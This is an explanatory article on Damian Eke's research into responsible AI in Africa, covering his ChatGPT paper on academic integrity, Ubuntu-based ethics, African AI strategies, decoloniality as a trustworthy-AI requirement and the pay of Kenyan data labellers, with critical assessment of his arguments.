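# Damian Eke on responsible AI in Africa and decolonial AI ethics

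## Damian Eke's career and his approach to technology ethics

Damian Okaibedi Eke is a philosopher of technology at the University of Nottingham in England. He works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and of research data. Much of his writing concerns Africa, and most of it is co-written. His main claim is that people who build, buy or regulate AI for use in Africa should start from African values and African data, and that Africans should have a real part in the decisions. He directs this claim at the AI industry and its ethical guidance, both dominated by companies and experts from the Global North. The Global North is, roughly, the world's richer and more industrialised countries, and the Global South is the poorer ones.

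Eke studied philosophy before taking a doctorate in computer ethics at De Montfort University in Leicester, according to the UNGA76 Science Summit's 2021 biography, *Damian Eke*. He became a research fellow in the university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, where he also coordinated data governance for the Human Brain Project, a large European Union brain research programme. Data governance covers the rules, roles and procedures for deciding who may collect, share and use data, and for what purposes.

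He was still at De Montfort in early 2023 and has since moved to the University of Nottingham. The university's staff page *Damian Eke* (December 2025), its *School of Computer Science* staff list (January 2026) and RAi UK's *Dr. Damian Eke* (mid-2026) all give his post as Transitional Assistant Professor in the School of Computer Science. RAi UK (Responsible AI UK) is a publicly funded national research programme. Eke belongs to its core research team and represents Nottingham on its board for early-career researchers.

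### Projects

Two of his projects concern brain data. BRIDGE (Brain Research International Data Governance & Exchange) is a three-year project funded by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, gave the example of a researcher in Brazil who wants to strengthen a study with data from Cameroon but cannot, because countries differ in their data laws, research ethics and access to technology. The BRIDGE team wants to write a framework that researchers could follow across borders. In December 2025, more than 50 people, including lawyers, ethicists and neuroscientists, met in Johannesburg to work towards it, and BRIDGE plans a handbook on sharing data within and between countries. De Montfort University's *DMU expert part of new projects to advance responsible sharing* put the budget at $2.6 million and named the University of Texas as the project's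 leader. Nottingham lists Eke as a principal investigator, presumably for its share of the work.

The other is the African Brain Data Science Academy, a two-week course that Eke directs. In *Expanding MRI Research in Africa*, an article for the Kavli Foundation, which helps fund the course, Glass explains that it was created because Africa has nearly 18% of the world's people but contributes less than 1% of research using magnetic resonance imaging, the standard way to scan a living brain. Few scanners in Africa are used for research, and most of the radiologists who could run them trained only for medical work. Eke and Eberechi Wogu, of the University of Port Harcourt in Nigeria, founded a network to produce and share more African brain data, and Eke developed the course to train people for it. More than 300 people from 16 African countries applied for the first course, held in Nigeria in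 late 2023, and the organisers accepted 45. The 2026 course is scheduled for 23 November to 6 December in Kigali, according to the *ABDS Academy* page of EBRAINS, the research platform where Eke also worked on data governance.

His Nottingham profile also lists him as a co-investigator on STRATEGIC, a European-funded project on digital health tools in sub-Saharan Africa. Hospitals and researchers there increasingly use these tools, some of which include AI, but the committees that review medical research often have no procedure for the questions these tools raise. According to Global Health EDCTP3's *Enhancing oversight of digital health technology*, the team, led by the Ghana Health Service, will map existing law and ethics rules, study five uses of the technology, write a new oversight framework with people from the region, and test new review procedures.

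The same profile lists RAISE as current, but that project ended on 31 May 2025. It produced guidance for small businesses on generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Bernd Carsten Stahl, who had directed the De Montfort centre before his own move to Nottingham, led the project, and Eke was on the team. They worked through 12 case studies in Britain, Nigeria, Kenya, Cameroon, Zimbabwe and South Africa. RAi UK's *RAISE* page reports a measurable impact, but the concrete results it describes are small. One business wrote a privacy policy and terms of use after dealing with the researchers, and Trilateral Research, a partner company, now uses the findings in its consulting. Neither result shows whether the guidance led the businesses to use AI better.

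### Responsible innovation, responsible AI, trustworthy AI

Eke's work draws on three overlapping ideas. The oldest, responsible research and innovation, grew largely out of European research policy. Researchers who follow it consider a technology's social effects and involve the public while they can still change the technology. RAi UK's *RAKE*, about another project in the same British programme, lists the usual parts of the approach as working with stakeholders, anticipating consequences, considering effects on people and the environment, reflecting, and responding. The RAISE researchers followed this approach by holding three workshops in which small firms helped write the guidance meant for them (RAi UK, 2024).

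The approach's European origin is itself a problem. *Responsible AI in Africa* (Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye, 2023), the first of two books Eke has co-edited on the subject, cites earlier work by Kutoma Wakunuma and others, who wanted to rethink the approach for the Global South. They argued that community initiatives and indigenous knowledge should count as responsible innovation, even where nobody has used the European vocabulary.

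The three editors use "responsible AI" to mean AI that complies with the law (including human rights law), is ethically responsible, and is acceptable in the society and culture where people use it. In their view, responsibility involves both control over a system and accountability for what it does. In a later chapter, Eke, Schmidt Shilukobo Chintu and Wakunuma adopt three conditions from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. The people involved must be willing to accept responsibility for the effects of AI, have working methods for making systems sensitive to human values, and understand that the same system can affect different cultures differently.

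Trustworthy AI began as a European policy term. An expert group set up by the European Commission in 2018 decided that AI deserves trust when it is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, meaning that people still make their own decisions and can supervise the system. The others are safety and technical soundness, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability for the system's results.

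In the second book, *Trustworthy AI*, Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues (2025) doubt that this list can be applied directly in Africa. The meaning of "human agency" depends on what one takes a person to be, and expectations about privacy differ too.

*What is Responsible AI vs. Trustworthy AI for Africans?* (2025), a guest post on the technology and development site ICTworks, describes responsible AI as a theoretical approach to everyone's role in making good systems, and trustworthy AI as the practical side. That is a fair description of how people use the terms, but the definitions differ more precisely in what they add to law and ethics, which both include. The European experts add robustness, meaning mainly that the system works reliably, with some regard for its social setting, while Eke and his co-editors add acceptability to the society concerned.

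Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a program that is accurate, secure, explainable and fair between individuals. The program might do well on most of the seven requirements, but it would still fail the test of acceptability if the lender's customers borrow and repay as families and believe that scoring one person alone misrepresents who owes what. A team following responsible research and innovation would have consulted those customers before writing the program.

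### Ubuntu and ujamaa

The family in that example points to two ideas that recur in African work on technology ethics. One is Ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa that philosophers use for the view that someone becomes fully a person through relations with other people. Eke and his co-authors explain it as "I am because we are". A designer who applied this view would consider how a system affects the ties within a community as well as the rights of each user. Dignum, in her chapter for Eke and colleagues, suggests that Ubuntu could complement what she regards as a mainly individualistic view of AI.

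Ujamaa is Swahili for familyhood, or brotherhood, as Eke and his co-authors translate it. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, used it to name his African form of socialism, in which villagers would share land, work and what they produced. His government later moved millions of rural people into collective villages, many by force. Anyone who offers ujamaa as a guide for AI therefore has to say whether they mean the ideal of mutual help or the political history, and who would speak for the community.

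### The ChatGPT paper

In *ChatGPT and the rise of generative AI*, Eke (2023) applied this way of thinking to a new problem for universities. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* on 20 February 2023, less than three months after the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text). Eke asked whether ChatGPT threatened academic integrity. The paper is a short commentary based on press reports and early academic tests, such as those in which ChatGPT passed a law school exam and an exam for a master's degree in business. Eke did not run an experiment or collect figures on cheating.

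He follows an international body in the field in defining academic integrity as a commitment to six values: honesty, trust, fairness, respect, responsibility and courage. A student who hands in generated text as original work violates them. Eke compares this with contract cheating, where students pay someone else to write their essays. Unlike those services, ChatGPT was free, and students could keep adjusting the question and pick the best of several answers.

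Eke is more hesitant to call it plagiarism. He leaves open whose property the student has stolen, if plagiarism is the theft of intellectual property, and whom the theft has damaged. His case doesn't depend on the answers because it rests on dishonesty, and a student can be dishonest about the source of an essay without stealing from anyone. He concludes that the way people use these tools "could surely undermine academic integrity". The wording is odd, but it fits his evidence, which showed what ChatGPT could do and very little about how students were using it.

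Eke thought a ban on AI text generators would be unsustainable. He wanted universities to explicitly treat unacknowledged use of generated text as dishonesty, train staff and students to use the tools, and agree with journals and publishers on how to acknowledge them. In the meantime, he suggested that writers record the date and the prompts they used and quote no more than a paragraph directly, though this works only for people who already intend to be honest.

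For everybody else, Eke saw two ways forward. One was to detect generated text. Universities that wished to keep the written essay as it was would need a reliable detection tool, which he expected to take time, a lot of money and the cooperation of the companies that make the models. OpenAI had just released a free classifier for this purpose, but warned against using it as the main basis for a decision. Eke welcomed the classifier but called it insufficient. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

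The other way was to change what examiners mark. Eke suggested assessing the thinking that goes into an essay more than the finished text, with oral exams as a supplement. For programming courses, he wanted an interview to be a major part of the assessment, so that students would have to explain what their code does. He was writing about a model that could handle basic questions on data structures and algorithms. Later models write much longer and better programs, so a working program is now even weaker evidence of what a student knows. This second proposal has held up better than the first because an examiner who questions a student in person does not need to know which model the student may have used. Eke does not discuss the staff time this requires, which is considerable for large classes.

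The part of the paper closest to his other work concerns universities in low- and middle-income countries. Many of them, he writes, cannot pay for Turnitin or other programs that check essays for copying, so ChatGPT could worsen an existing cheating problem. His support for the claim about cheating is thin, since he cites only one study, published in 2022, of Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Jordan, and Saudi Arabia is a high-income country. His point about money does not depend on that study. A remedy that requires an expensive licence will reach rich universities first and some poor ones never, so Eke asks for tools that everyone can afford. He also commends OpenAI for consulting teachers in the United States and asks it to consult teachers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries.

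That request raises the question of who sets the rules for a technology that many societies share, which runs through both his brain-data work and his work on Africa. Eke, Bernard and colleagues point out in *International data governance for neuroscience* that a brain research project that crosses borders has to deal with different laws, policies and ethical principles at once. A common framework would help. In AI, however, others have already written a common framework. Eke and Reyes Cruz complain in *Decolonising AI*, their account of a workshop held at Nottingham in May 2024, that developing countries in Africa, Latin America and Central Asia are often left out when experts draw up global guidelines. Eke can hold both positions if he objects to how the rules are made and not to shared rules as such. The Johannesburg meeting and the course for African researchers are attempts to make them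 differently. Customers also have a say, though, and may not always want what he hopes they will. The RAISE team found that some African customers appear to prefer language models made outside Africa, according to RAi UK (2025).

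## The argument for African values and voices in AI ethics

Eke's complaint about who writes the rules for AI rests on an argument that he, Wakunuma and Akintoye make in the introduction to their 2023 book. They do not number its steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. What people mean by fairness, privacy or trust depends on their culture.
2. The guidelines that dominate AI ethics draw on the moral traditions of Western Europe, North America and East Asia.
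3. Africa has moral traditions of its own that could inform the same debate.
4. Leaving these traditions out therefore wrongs Africans, and it leads to AI systems that suit African societies badly.

Eke and colleagues support the claim about culture with research on the Nordic countries, where cultural values influenced what national AI policies meant by trust, transparency and openness. Their main evidence about who shaped the debate is a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. They found 11 principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, privacy, doing good, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. The editors add that none of the 84 was written in or for Africa.

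Jobin and her co-authors also found that organisations used the same words for different things and drew different recommendations from them. This supports the editors' argument, because organisations that share a list of principles may still disagree about what those principles mean and require. But it doesn't show that culture causes the disagreements. They arose among documents written outside Africa, and a company and a regulator in the same city can differ over transparency simply because one of them has more to hide.

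The sample of 84 guidelines was also old by the time the book came out. In her chapter, Dignum puts the number of AI policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports at more than 600. Another contributor, the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, had chaired the expert group that drafted a recommendation on AI ethics for UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. Member states adopted it in November 2021. Ruttkamp-Bloem, who was well placed to judge, still writes that Africa "has been more or less excluded from AI ethics debates globally". Her own role is an exception to that exclusion, and the editors' count of guidelines doesn't include it.

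### From absence to injustice

The editors argue that a global debate about responsible AI without African perspectives amounts to epistemic injustice, which means unfairly discounting people as sources of knowledge because of who they are. A doctor commits epistemic injustice if she ignores a patient's account of his pain because of his accent.

The editors infer injustice from absence rather quickly. They say the reasons for the absence are not their focus, but the charge depends on those reasons. If a committee received African proposals and ignored them because they were African, the charge would plainly hold. If few African organisations had the staff and money to write guidelines, people might still call the situation unjust, but nobody would have discounted what Africans knew. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who made the term widely known, also described a form that can occur without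 a prejudiced listener, in which a group has had so little part in making the shared vocabulary that it lacks the words for its own experience. That form would fit the editors' case better, but they would have to show what the present vocabulary prevents Africans from saying.

The practical conclusion has less support. Eke and his co-editors warn that ignoring African contexts will lead to "ineffective or misguided applications". This is plausible, but neither the introduction nor Eke's later chapter with Chintu and Wakunuma describes a system that failed in Africa because its makers held the wrong values.

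### Forgotten narratives

Eke had already looked into the reasons for the absence with George Ogoh, then a colleague at De Montfort, in *Forgotten African AI Narratives and the future of AI in Africa* (Eke and Ogoh, 2022). The paper deals with AI narratives, the stories, beliefs, media reports and works of art through which a society pictures intelligent machines. They took the idea from a University of Cambridge and Royal Society project that had studied material from Greek myths to newspaper reports. Eke and Ogoh think such stories influence what engineers build and what governments fear. They point to the similarity between smartphones and the communicators in *Star Trek*, and to references to science fiction in French and British policy documents, but admit that the effect is hard to measure.

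The organisers held a 60-minute online session at the Mozilla Festival (MozFest) in March 2021 to ask why African narratives were missing. They divided the sixteen attendees at random between two breakout rooms and collected their ideas on a shared whiteboard.

The participants thought that African media gave AI too little coverage. They also said that Africans had too small a part in designing AI and too few prominent voices in the debate, which they blamed on weak teaching of science and mathematics, made worse by corruption and gender inequality. Nobody kept a central record of African AI research, and African scholars had trouble getting published. Most of these problems are shortages rather than prejudice, but the trouble with publishing could be either, depending on whether journals' fees or their editors are the obstacle. Josepine Fernow, who summarised the paper for The Ethics Blog,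 suggests that people may come to undervalue African experts where Northern stories dominate.

Participants also asked whether Africa has early fiction about what machines could be or do. Eke and Ogoh leave the question unanswered, although the word "forgotten" in their paper's title implies that such stories once existed. There is recent African science fiction, such as *Pumzi*, a Kenyan short film by Wanuri Kahiu about water scarcity in a future Africa. An article from the Global Center on AI Governance, which runs an observatory on responsible AI in Africa, discusses the film, but it is too recent to count as early fiction and its subject is water, not machines. Somebody would have to search oral literature, novels and films in many languages to answer the participants' question.

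The paper ends with four recommendations:

- Identify and promote narratives that come from ordinary people's history, myths, beliefs and hopes, and not only from industry.
- Base AI ethics in Africa on African moral principles such as Ubuntu and ujamaa.
- Give priority to science education.
- Bring more diverse voices into the global debate.

Eke and Ogoh consider science education especially urgent, so they too seem to see a lack of skills as a large part of the problem. A session this small can suggest explanations worth testing, but it cannot show how many Africans share them or which matters most. The description of the method does not include the participants' countries or occupations. The participants had also chosen to attend a session whose title already described the narratives as forgotten.

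### The 2023 book and its roadmap

*Responsible AI in Africa* was partly meant to supply the missing voices. Its contributors write about subjects including ethics policy, obstacles to adopting AI, chatbots in Nigerian banks and AI strategies in North Africa. Tom Kwanya of the Technical University of Kenya wrote one of the few chapters with new data. He asked how Kenyans would feel about working beside "co-bots", robots designed to share a workspace with people.

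Kwanya interviewed 20 information scientists by telephone, choosing them for their expertise. All had heard of co-bots, but none knew of one in a Kenyan library, archive or similar workplace, so they were imagining a machine they had never worked with. All 20 were willing to share a workspace with one, but they disagreed about whether it would be a colleague or a tool. One called work a God-given human responsibility that a machine could only help with. Another complained that a co-bot "lacks the attributes of brotherhood in the workspace" because it does not eat and so brings no lunch to share.

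The remark about lunch is what the editors hope to hear, because it concerns ties between colleagues and would probably not appear on a standard list of AI risks. However, Kwanya had no comparison group. Librarians outside Africa might raise the same objection, and without asking them it is impossible to tell whether it is specifically African.

In the second-to-last chapter, Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma turn the argument into a roadmap with three parts. Africans should decide what they want AI to do for them, considering their needs, hopes and fears and who owns the data and algorithms. They should identify the African values that developers ought to build into AI systems. They should also involve people of different countries, languages, professions and social backgrounds in designing the frameworks. The roadmap lists things to consider but includes no assigned tasks, deadlines or method for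 settling disagreements.

The chapter's central question is whose values AI should align with. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with chosen human values. The three authors observe that work on it has relied on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their results, deontology, which judges them by duties, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. They write that none of these theories has roots in Africa. This claim is too strong. In the foreword to the same book, the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh sees possible links between virtue ethics and African ethics, which he describes as character-oriented. People can also live by ideas that began elsewhere, as hundreds of millions of Africans do with Islam.

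As an example of a system made with African data, the chapter describes face-recognition software that BACE Group, a Ghanaian company, built for the local market. The Ivorian researcher Charlette N'Guessan led the team. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown in 2018 that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did worst on darker-skinned women. N'Guessan's team trained its software on more diverse faces. The chapter reports that the software can accurately identify black people, but gives no error rates.

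Even if the software is as accurate as the authors believe, the example suggests only that African data can correct a technical fault. It does not support the case for a distinctively African ethic, since people can see without one that software should recognise its users. Accuracy also does not guarantee responsible use. The same chapter says that Kenyan police use face recognition made by the Chinese company Huawei, and that Uganda's government reportedly bought similar technology to spy on political opponents. Those opponents would be worse off if the system were more accurate.

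### Which African values?

Africa has an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 languages, as Coeckelbergh notes, and no single moral code. The editors accept that African societies differ, but reply that Africans share values which communities describe in different ways. That may be true of hospitality or respect for elders, but it doesn't help where Africans disagree. South Africa's constitution forbids discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, while a 2023 law in Uganda punishes gay sex with life imprisonment. A developer building a sexual-health chatbot for both countries can't find out what it should tell gay men by asking what African values are.

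The editors can answer this because their definition of responsible AI includes compliance with human rights law, so a developer who followed the definition would give the advice. But this answer puts a standard meant for all human beings above local acceptability. Coeckelbergh holds a similar view. He writes that ethics is "partly a universal matter" and that people everywhere share similar needs, though he also wants Westerners to learn from African ethics. Ruttkamp-Bloem likewise wants to rethink how Westerners formulate AI principles without weakening the protection those principles offer.

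Another chapter in the book supports them. Favour Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye found that 10 of Nigeria's 22 commercial banks had used chatbots, and counted seven of the ten chatbots as female. They object that an always available, always polite female assistant reinforces stereotypes about women, as UNESCO had already said of voice assistants worldwide. Women in Nigeria and elsewhere have reason to care about this. The most defensible version of the editors' argument is therefore that many principles are shared, but Africans should help decide what those principles require and which come first.

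Ubuntu might guide those decisions, but it is hard to turn into design rules. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma's list of Nigerian systems includes Debtors Africa, which uses AI to keep a searchable database of people who have not repaid their debts. A follower of Ubuntu could defend the service because a community that lends to its members needs to know who has not repaid, or condemn it for shaming people and cutting them off from the community that makes them who they are. The authors don't ask which view is right. Working through a few such cases would have strengthened their argument more than restating the principle.

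Published criticism of Eke by name is scarce, but Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke raise a related objection in *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, published in Africa Is a Country. They write that talk of Ubuntu at its best makes people ask what idea of a human being AI is based on, but at its worst is symbolic and romantic, adding a moral vocabulary to AI ethics without shifting any authority over infrastructure, money or technical standards. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma had partly anticipated this. They warn that whoever holds the data and the algorithms will hold the power, and they include ownership in their roadmap, but they do not explain how Africans would gain it.

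### General-purpose models

Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma confine their chapter to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks. They finished it before ChatGPT appeared and regarded more general AI as only a possibility. Eke and Ogoh include general AI and superintelligence, but only to ask that African narratives inform how people think about them.

The editors assume that developers design AI to solve problems in a particular context, so the values of that context belong in the design. This works for a program that detects crop diseases in Cameroon, whose developers can consult Cameroonian farmers. A company that trains a general-purpose model has no such context, because a farmer in Cameroon and a lawyer in Toronto will use the same model. The company first trains the model on a vast body of text, then uses people's judgements or written principles to train it further to give some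 kinds of answers rather than others. A Cameroonian firm that builds on the model usually comes in after both stages. It can add instructions, and sometimes more training, but the other company has already shaped how the model tends to respond.

The complaint about fairness is stronger now that a few companies choose the default behaviour for users everywhere. The Global Center on AI Governance cites research in which language models' results on psychological tasks most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Such findings date quickly, because companies keep replacing their models. A current model can reason from Ubuntu if a user asks it to, but most users will never ask, so they will get the default. The article also raises the question of whose idea of intelligence the companies want to match, and reports that people in Zambia count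 social responsibility as part of intelligence. Adopting that idea might change what companies test for, though not what today's models can do.

But the remedy becomes harder, because consulting local people would have to influence the training rules of foreign companies, which have no obligation to listen. Africans can also build their own models. Nyamnjoh and Timcke mention InkubaLM, from the company Lelapa AI, as an example of technology made for places with few resources, but they warn that a model can work in African languages and still belong to a system that outsiders control. The RAISE team also found that some African customers seem to prefer foreign models, which is a further difficulty.

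### African AI strategies

In *Responsible AI, SDGs, and AI Governance in Africa* (2022), Wakunuma, Ogoh and colleagues, including Eke, used two international policy trackers and found that African countries lagged behind others in the Global South in developing ways to govern AI.

The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. In *What AU’s New Continental AI Strategy Means for African Businesses*, Hecks (2025) lists the strategy's five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment and cooperating. Williams (2026) reports in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* that these three countries have published their own plans. In November 2026 Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide its national strategy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Zimbabwe’s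 Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*.

Neighbouring countries are also working together on AI strategy. Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* that the bloc's ministers have a draft regional strategy to consider. COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, has begun consultations on national strategies across its 21 member states, Whitehead (2026) reports in *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*.

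South Africa, by contrast, withdrew its AI policy in April 2026 and so does not appear on the World Bank's map of economies with a national strategy, as Whitehead (2026) explains in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*. Yet Ruttkamp-Bloem, who led the drafting for UNESCO, is South African. Counting official documents, or the 84 guidelines, is a poor way to measure a country's part in the debate.

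The claim that nobody has written AI guidance in or for Africa is therefore out of date, but it is less clear whether the new guidance draws on African moral traditions. Kenya's plan, as Williams describes it, includes more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027, along with data centres and datasets for training local models. Nyamnjoh and Timcke read the African Union's strategy mainly as a promise to skip stages of industrial development. An African government can thus write its own strategy and still have roughly the same aims for AI as other governments.

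In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) treats the African Union's strategy as a way for its members to agree on positions before international negotiations reach their final stages. She asks how much they can achieve while a few actors still control infrastructure, agendas and concepts. Evidence that African values now count in the global debate would have to include a clause in an international agreement, or a rule in a company's training instructions, that Africans had asked for and got.

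## Decoloniality as a requirement for trustworthy AI

In *Decoloniality as an Essential Trustworthy AI Requirement*, a chapter of *Trustworthy AI*, Wakunuma, Ogoh, Akintoye and Eke (2025) offer wording for a rule that Africans could ask for. They want governments and developers to add decoloniality to the existing requirements for trustworthy AI, at least in Africa and other regions with a long colonial history.

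### What the words mean

Under colonialism, a foreign power took land, exploited labour and natural resources, and ran a society directly. Decolonisation usually means the end of that rule, as when Nigeria became independent in 1960. Coloniality refers to the patterns of power and knowledge that outlasted colonial rule and still favour the former colonisers. Decoloniality is the work of finding and dismantling those patterns.

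Wakunuma and colleagues compare decolonisation to making a stranger leave a house. Decoloniality, in this comparison, is the work that follows, in which the owners clean up, repair the damage, renovate to suit their own needs and taste, and make sure the stranger can return only as a visitor.

The four authors write that decoloniality "does not deny the validity of epistemologies from the Global North" (ways of establishing knowledge), but they want African needs, languages and values to have priority in AI made for Africa. Eke and Reyes Cruz report that the philosopher Patrice Haynes took a similar position at the Nottingham workshop in 2024, where she spoke of adding perspectives from outside Europe rather than removing European ones.

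Not everybody accepts that colonialism in Africa has ended. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, agrees with the African scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni that "coloniality" and "colonialism" tend to describe the same situation. If foreign companies still control what Africans depend on, Africans have more to do than undo the effects of past colonial rule.

### Where the chapter finds coloniality

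The four authors begin with data colonialism, in which foreign companies take people's data and keep most of the gain. They then point out that a handful of large companies, mainly in the United States, Europe and China, do most of the research and development, and that strict intellectual property rules make it harder for poorer countries to adapt the results. The point about intellectual property is weaker now that anyone can download and modify some capable models, but running them still takes expensive hardware, which few African firms own.

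The chapter calls this dependence "algorithmic colonialism", a term it takes from Abeba Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). Birhane, a cognitive scientist who was then a doctoral student in Dublin, argues that companies now use digital infrastructure to seek the kind of control that colonial governments sought by force. She rejects the business model of the large technology companies, but not Western AI as such.

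Her most convincing example comes from breast cancer screening rather than AI. She cites a study by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond, who found that mammograms, the X-ray screening rich countries use, are not an effective way to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, their cancers are more advanced when doctors see them, and treatment is scarce, so physical examination serves them better. An imported technology can therefore fail in Africa even if everyone agrees about values.

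The chapter also objects to the mining of cobalt and lithium for AI hardware. The four authors cite research on child labour and dangerous conditions in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These abuses are serious, but most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, so AI is probably responsible for only a small part of the demand. The authors' remaining complaints are that the datasets behind most models leave out African experience and that people outside Africa wrote the ethical standards.

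*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), from which the chapter takes much of its vocabulary, describes a problem the chapter omits: ethics dumping, the export of harmful practices to places with looser rules. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because those countries had weaker data protection laws than Britain. This example is stronger than most of the chapter's own because the company could not have admitted to British voters one of its reasons for choosing those countries.

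### Kenyan data labellers

The claim about low-paid labour is easier to check than the others. Data labellers tag photographs, review text and annotate video that companies use to train models. Skilled AI workers in Kenya and Uganda often earn less than $2 an hour, according to a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, summarised in Outsource Accelerator's *Kenyan, Ugandan AI workers face low pay despite expertise*. But "often" doesn't show what share of workers earn this little. WageIndicator, which collects data on wages, set up its own survey because so little was known about what these workers earn, as its *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* explains.

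Data labellers complain about more than pay. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, told the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people had worked for a full month without pay and had nobody to report it to. Some labellers say that the platform Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 while it still owed them money. Its parent company told AFP (2025) that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for every completed task. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former outsourced workers are seeking redress over their conditions.

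Responsibility is hard to assign because the technology companies often do not employ the labellers. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) profiles Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, mostly for outsourcing firms that serve companies such as Meta and Google. Clients can still set terms for such firms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told AFP that it requires its subcontractors to pay labellers at least $16 an hour, eight times UNCTAD's figure. This is the company's own account of its rule, and it does not show what labellers in Kenya receive.

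The chapter is right that many of these workers are badly paid and have little protection, but "exploitation" may not describe the whole situation. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries, in the University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026), points out that the jobs also bring income where there are few alternatives. She wants workers to have proper protection, psychological support and stable employment, which is compatible with keeping the jobs.

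It is also less certain that low pay is a form of coloniality. Wakunuma and colleagues argue mostly by resemblance, saying that AI work is "similar to" colonial labour and that data extraction "parallels" the extraction of resources. But companies look for cheap labour in many places, and the United States, home to many of the clients, never ruled Kenya. Mohamed and colleagues define coloniality as a continuity of power between coloniser and colonised, so the argument has to trace a historical connection as well as a resemblance. They point to research on how colonial history still affects labour regulation, and in Kenya the English language, which came with British rule, presumably helps to attract the work.

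The chapter does little of this tracing. It says there is "sufficient evidence from literature" that AI often repeats colonial patterns, but it cites only two works for that sentence, Mollema's philosophical essay and, evidently through a mistake in the references, a study of thyroid nodules in children.

### The proposed requirement

The chapter starts from the European expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI and a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which says that trustworthy AI should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, respectful of privacy, and fair. Wakunuma and colleagues think the European list leans towards human rights and precaution, and the American one towards markets and innovation. They argue that if Europeans and Americans may each define trustworthiness in light of their own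 politics, Africans may define it in light of their history.

They give five criteria for judging whether a system meets the new requirement:

- **Representation and inclusion:** how well the datasets and the development team represent the people concerned.
- **Community involvement:** whether local communities have a meaningful part in the work.
- **Cultural sensitivity:** how far the system takes account of local needs, languages and values.
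- **Economic and social impact:** what it does for the local economy and for people's power over their own lives.
- **Data sovereignty:** who owns or controls data collected in Africa.

Some of this is already in the European list, which covers fair treatment of different groups and benefit to society. The chapter mainly adds a concern with ownership and with who makes money. A program could be accurate, private and fair to its users while a foreign company owned all the data and underpaid the labellers, and the seven requirements would do little to reveal this.

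Most of the suggested methods are familiar. Companies or third parties could carry out ethical and social impact assessments or audits. They could also measure the diversity of datasets and teams. Standards bodies could certify systems as decolonial, and developers could collect comments from communities through surveys, interviews and public consultations.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to the format the chapter adopts. They argue that frameworks such as the European one treat trust as a property that engineers can design and assessors can check, and neglect how people come to trust something. Adding decoloniality as a requirement with its own criteria has the same weakness. Its practical advantage is that a health ministry can write it into a contract, which would be hard to do with a relationship.

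### Six questions at an eye clinic

The chapter ends its proposal with six critical questions for developers. An invented case shows how they might apply. A company in Boston sells a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. The company trained the program on photographs from American and Indian hospitals. At a clinic in Kano, in northern Nigeria, where most patients speak Hausa, a nurse photographs each patient's eyes and sends the pictures to the company's servers abroad. The program then advises the nurse whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The company held one meeting with patients before the launch, trained two nurses to use the camera, and pays the nurses a small fee for each patient.

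| Question, in short | Answer in the invented case | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers consider local languages, beliefs and values? | The program works only in English. | Clear on language. It is hard to say how a program that grades photographs would express solidarity. |
| Did they consider local data, and do local people or institutions own and control the datasets? | The training set has no Nigerian images, and the company controls everything. | A clear no. The question sets no minimum share of Nigerian images. |
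| Did they use local experts or, where there were none, help to train some? | No Nigerian eye specialist took part, although Nigeria has them. | A clear no. Training two nurses doesn't make up for it. |
| If they mine local resources, do they share the benefits fairly? | The company mines nothing and buys its equipment. | As worded, the question does not apply, wherever the metals came from. |
| Did the community have a voice and representation in the system's development and use? | Patients attended one meeting, shortly before the launch. | No threshold. |
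| Do local experts and workers receive fair pay? | The nurses receive a small fee. | No threshold. "Fair" could mean the minimum wage, a living wage or the American rate. |

The questions do reveal real faults. The company should have involved Nigerian specialists, and the clinic should have some control over its patients' images. But the first two questions ask partly whether developers "considered" something, so a company that briefly considered Hausa and rejected it could answer yes. The chapter also gives no rule for combining the answers, so it is unclear whether one failure is enough to fail the whole system, or whether good pay can compensate for foreign ownership.

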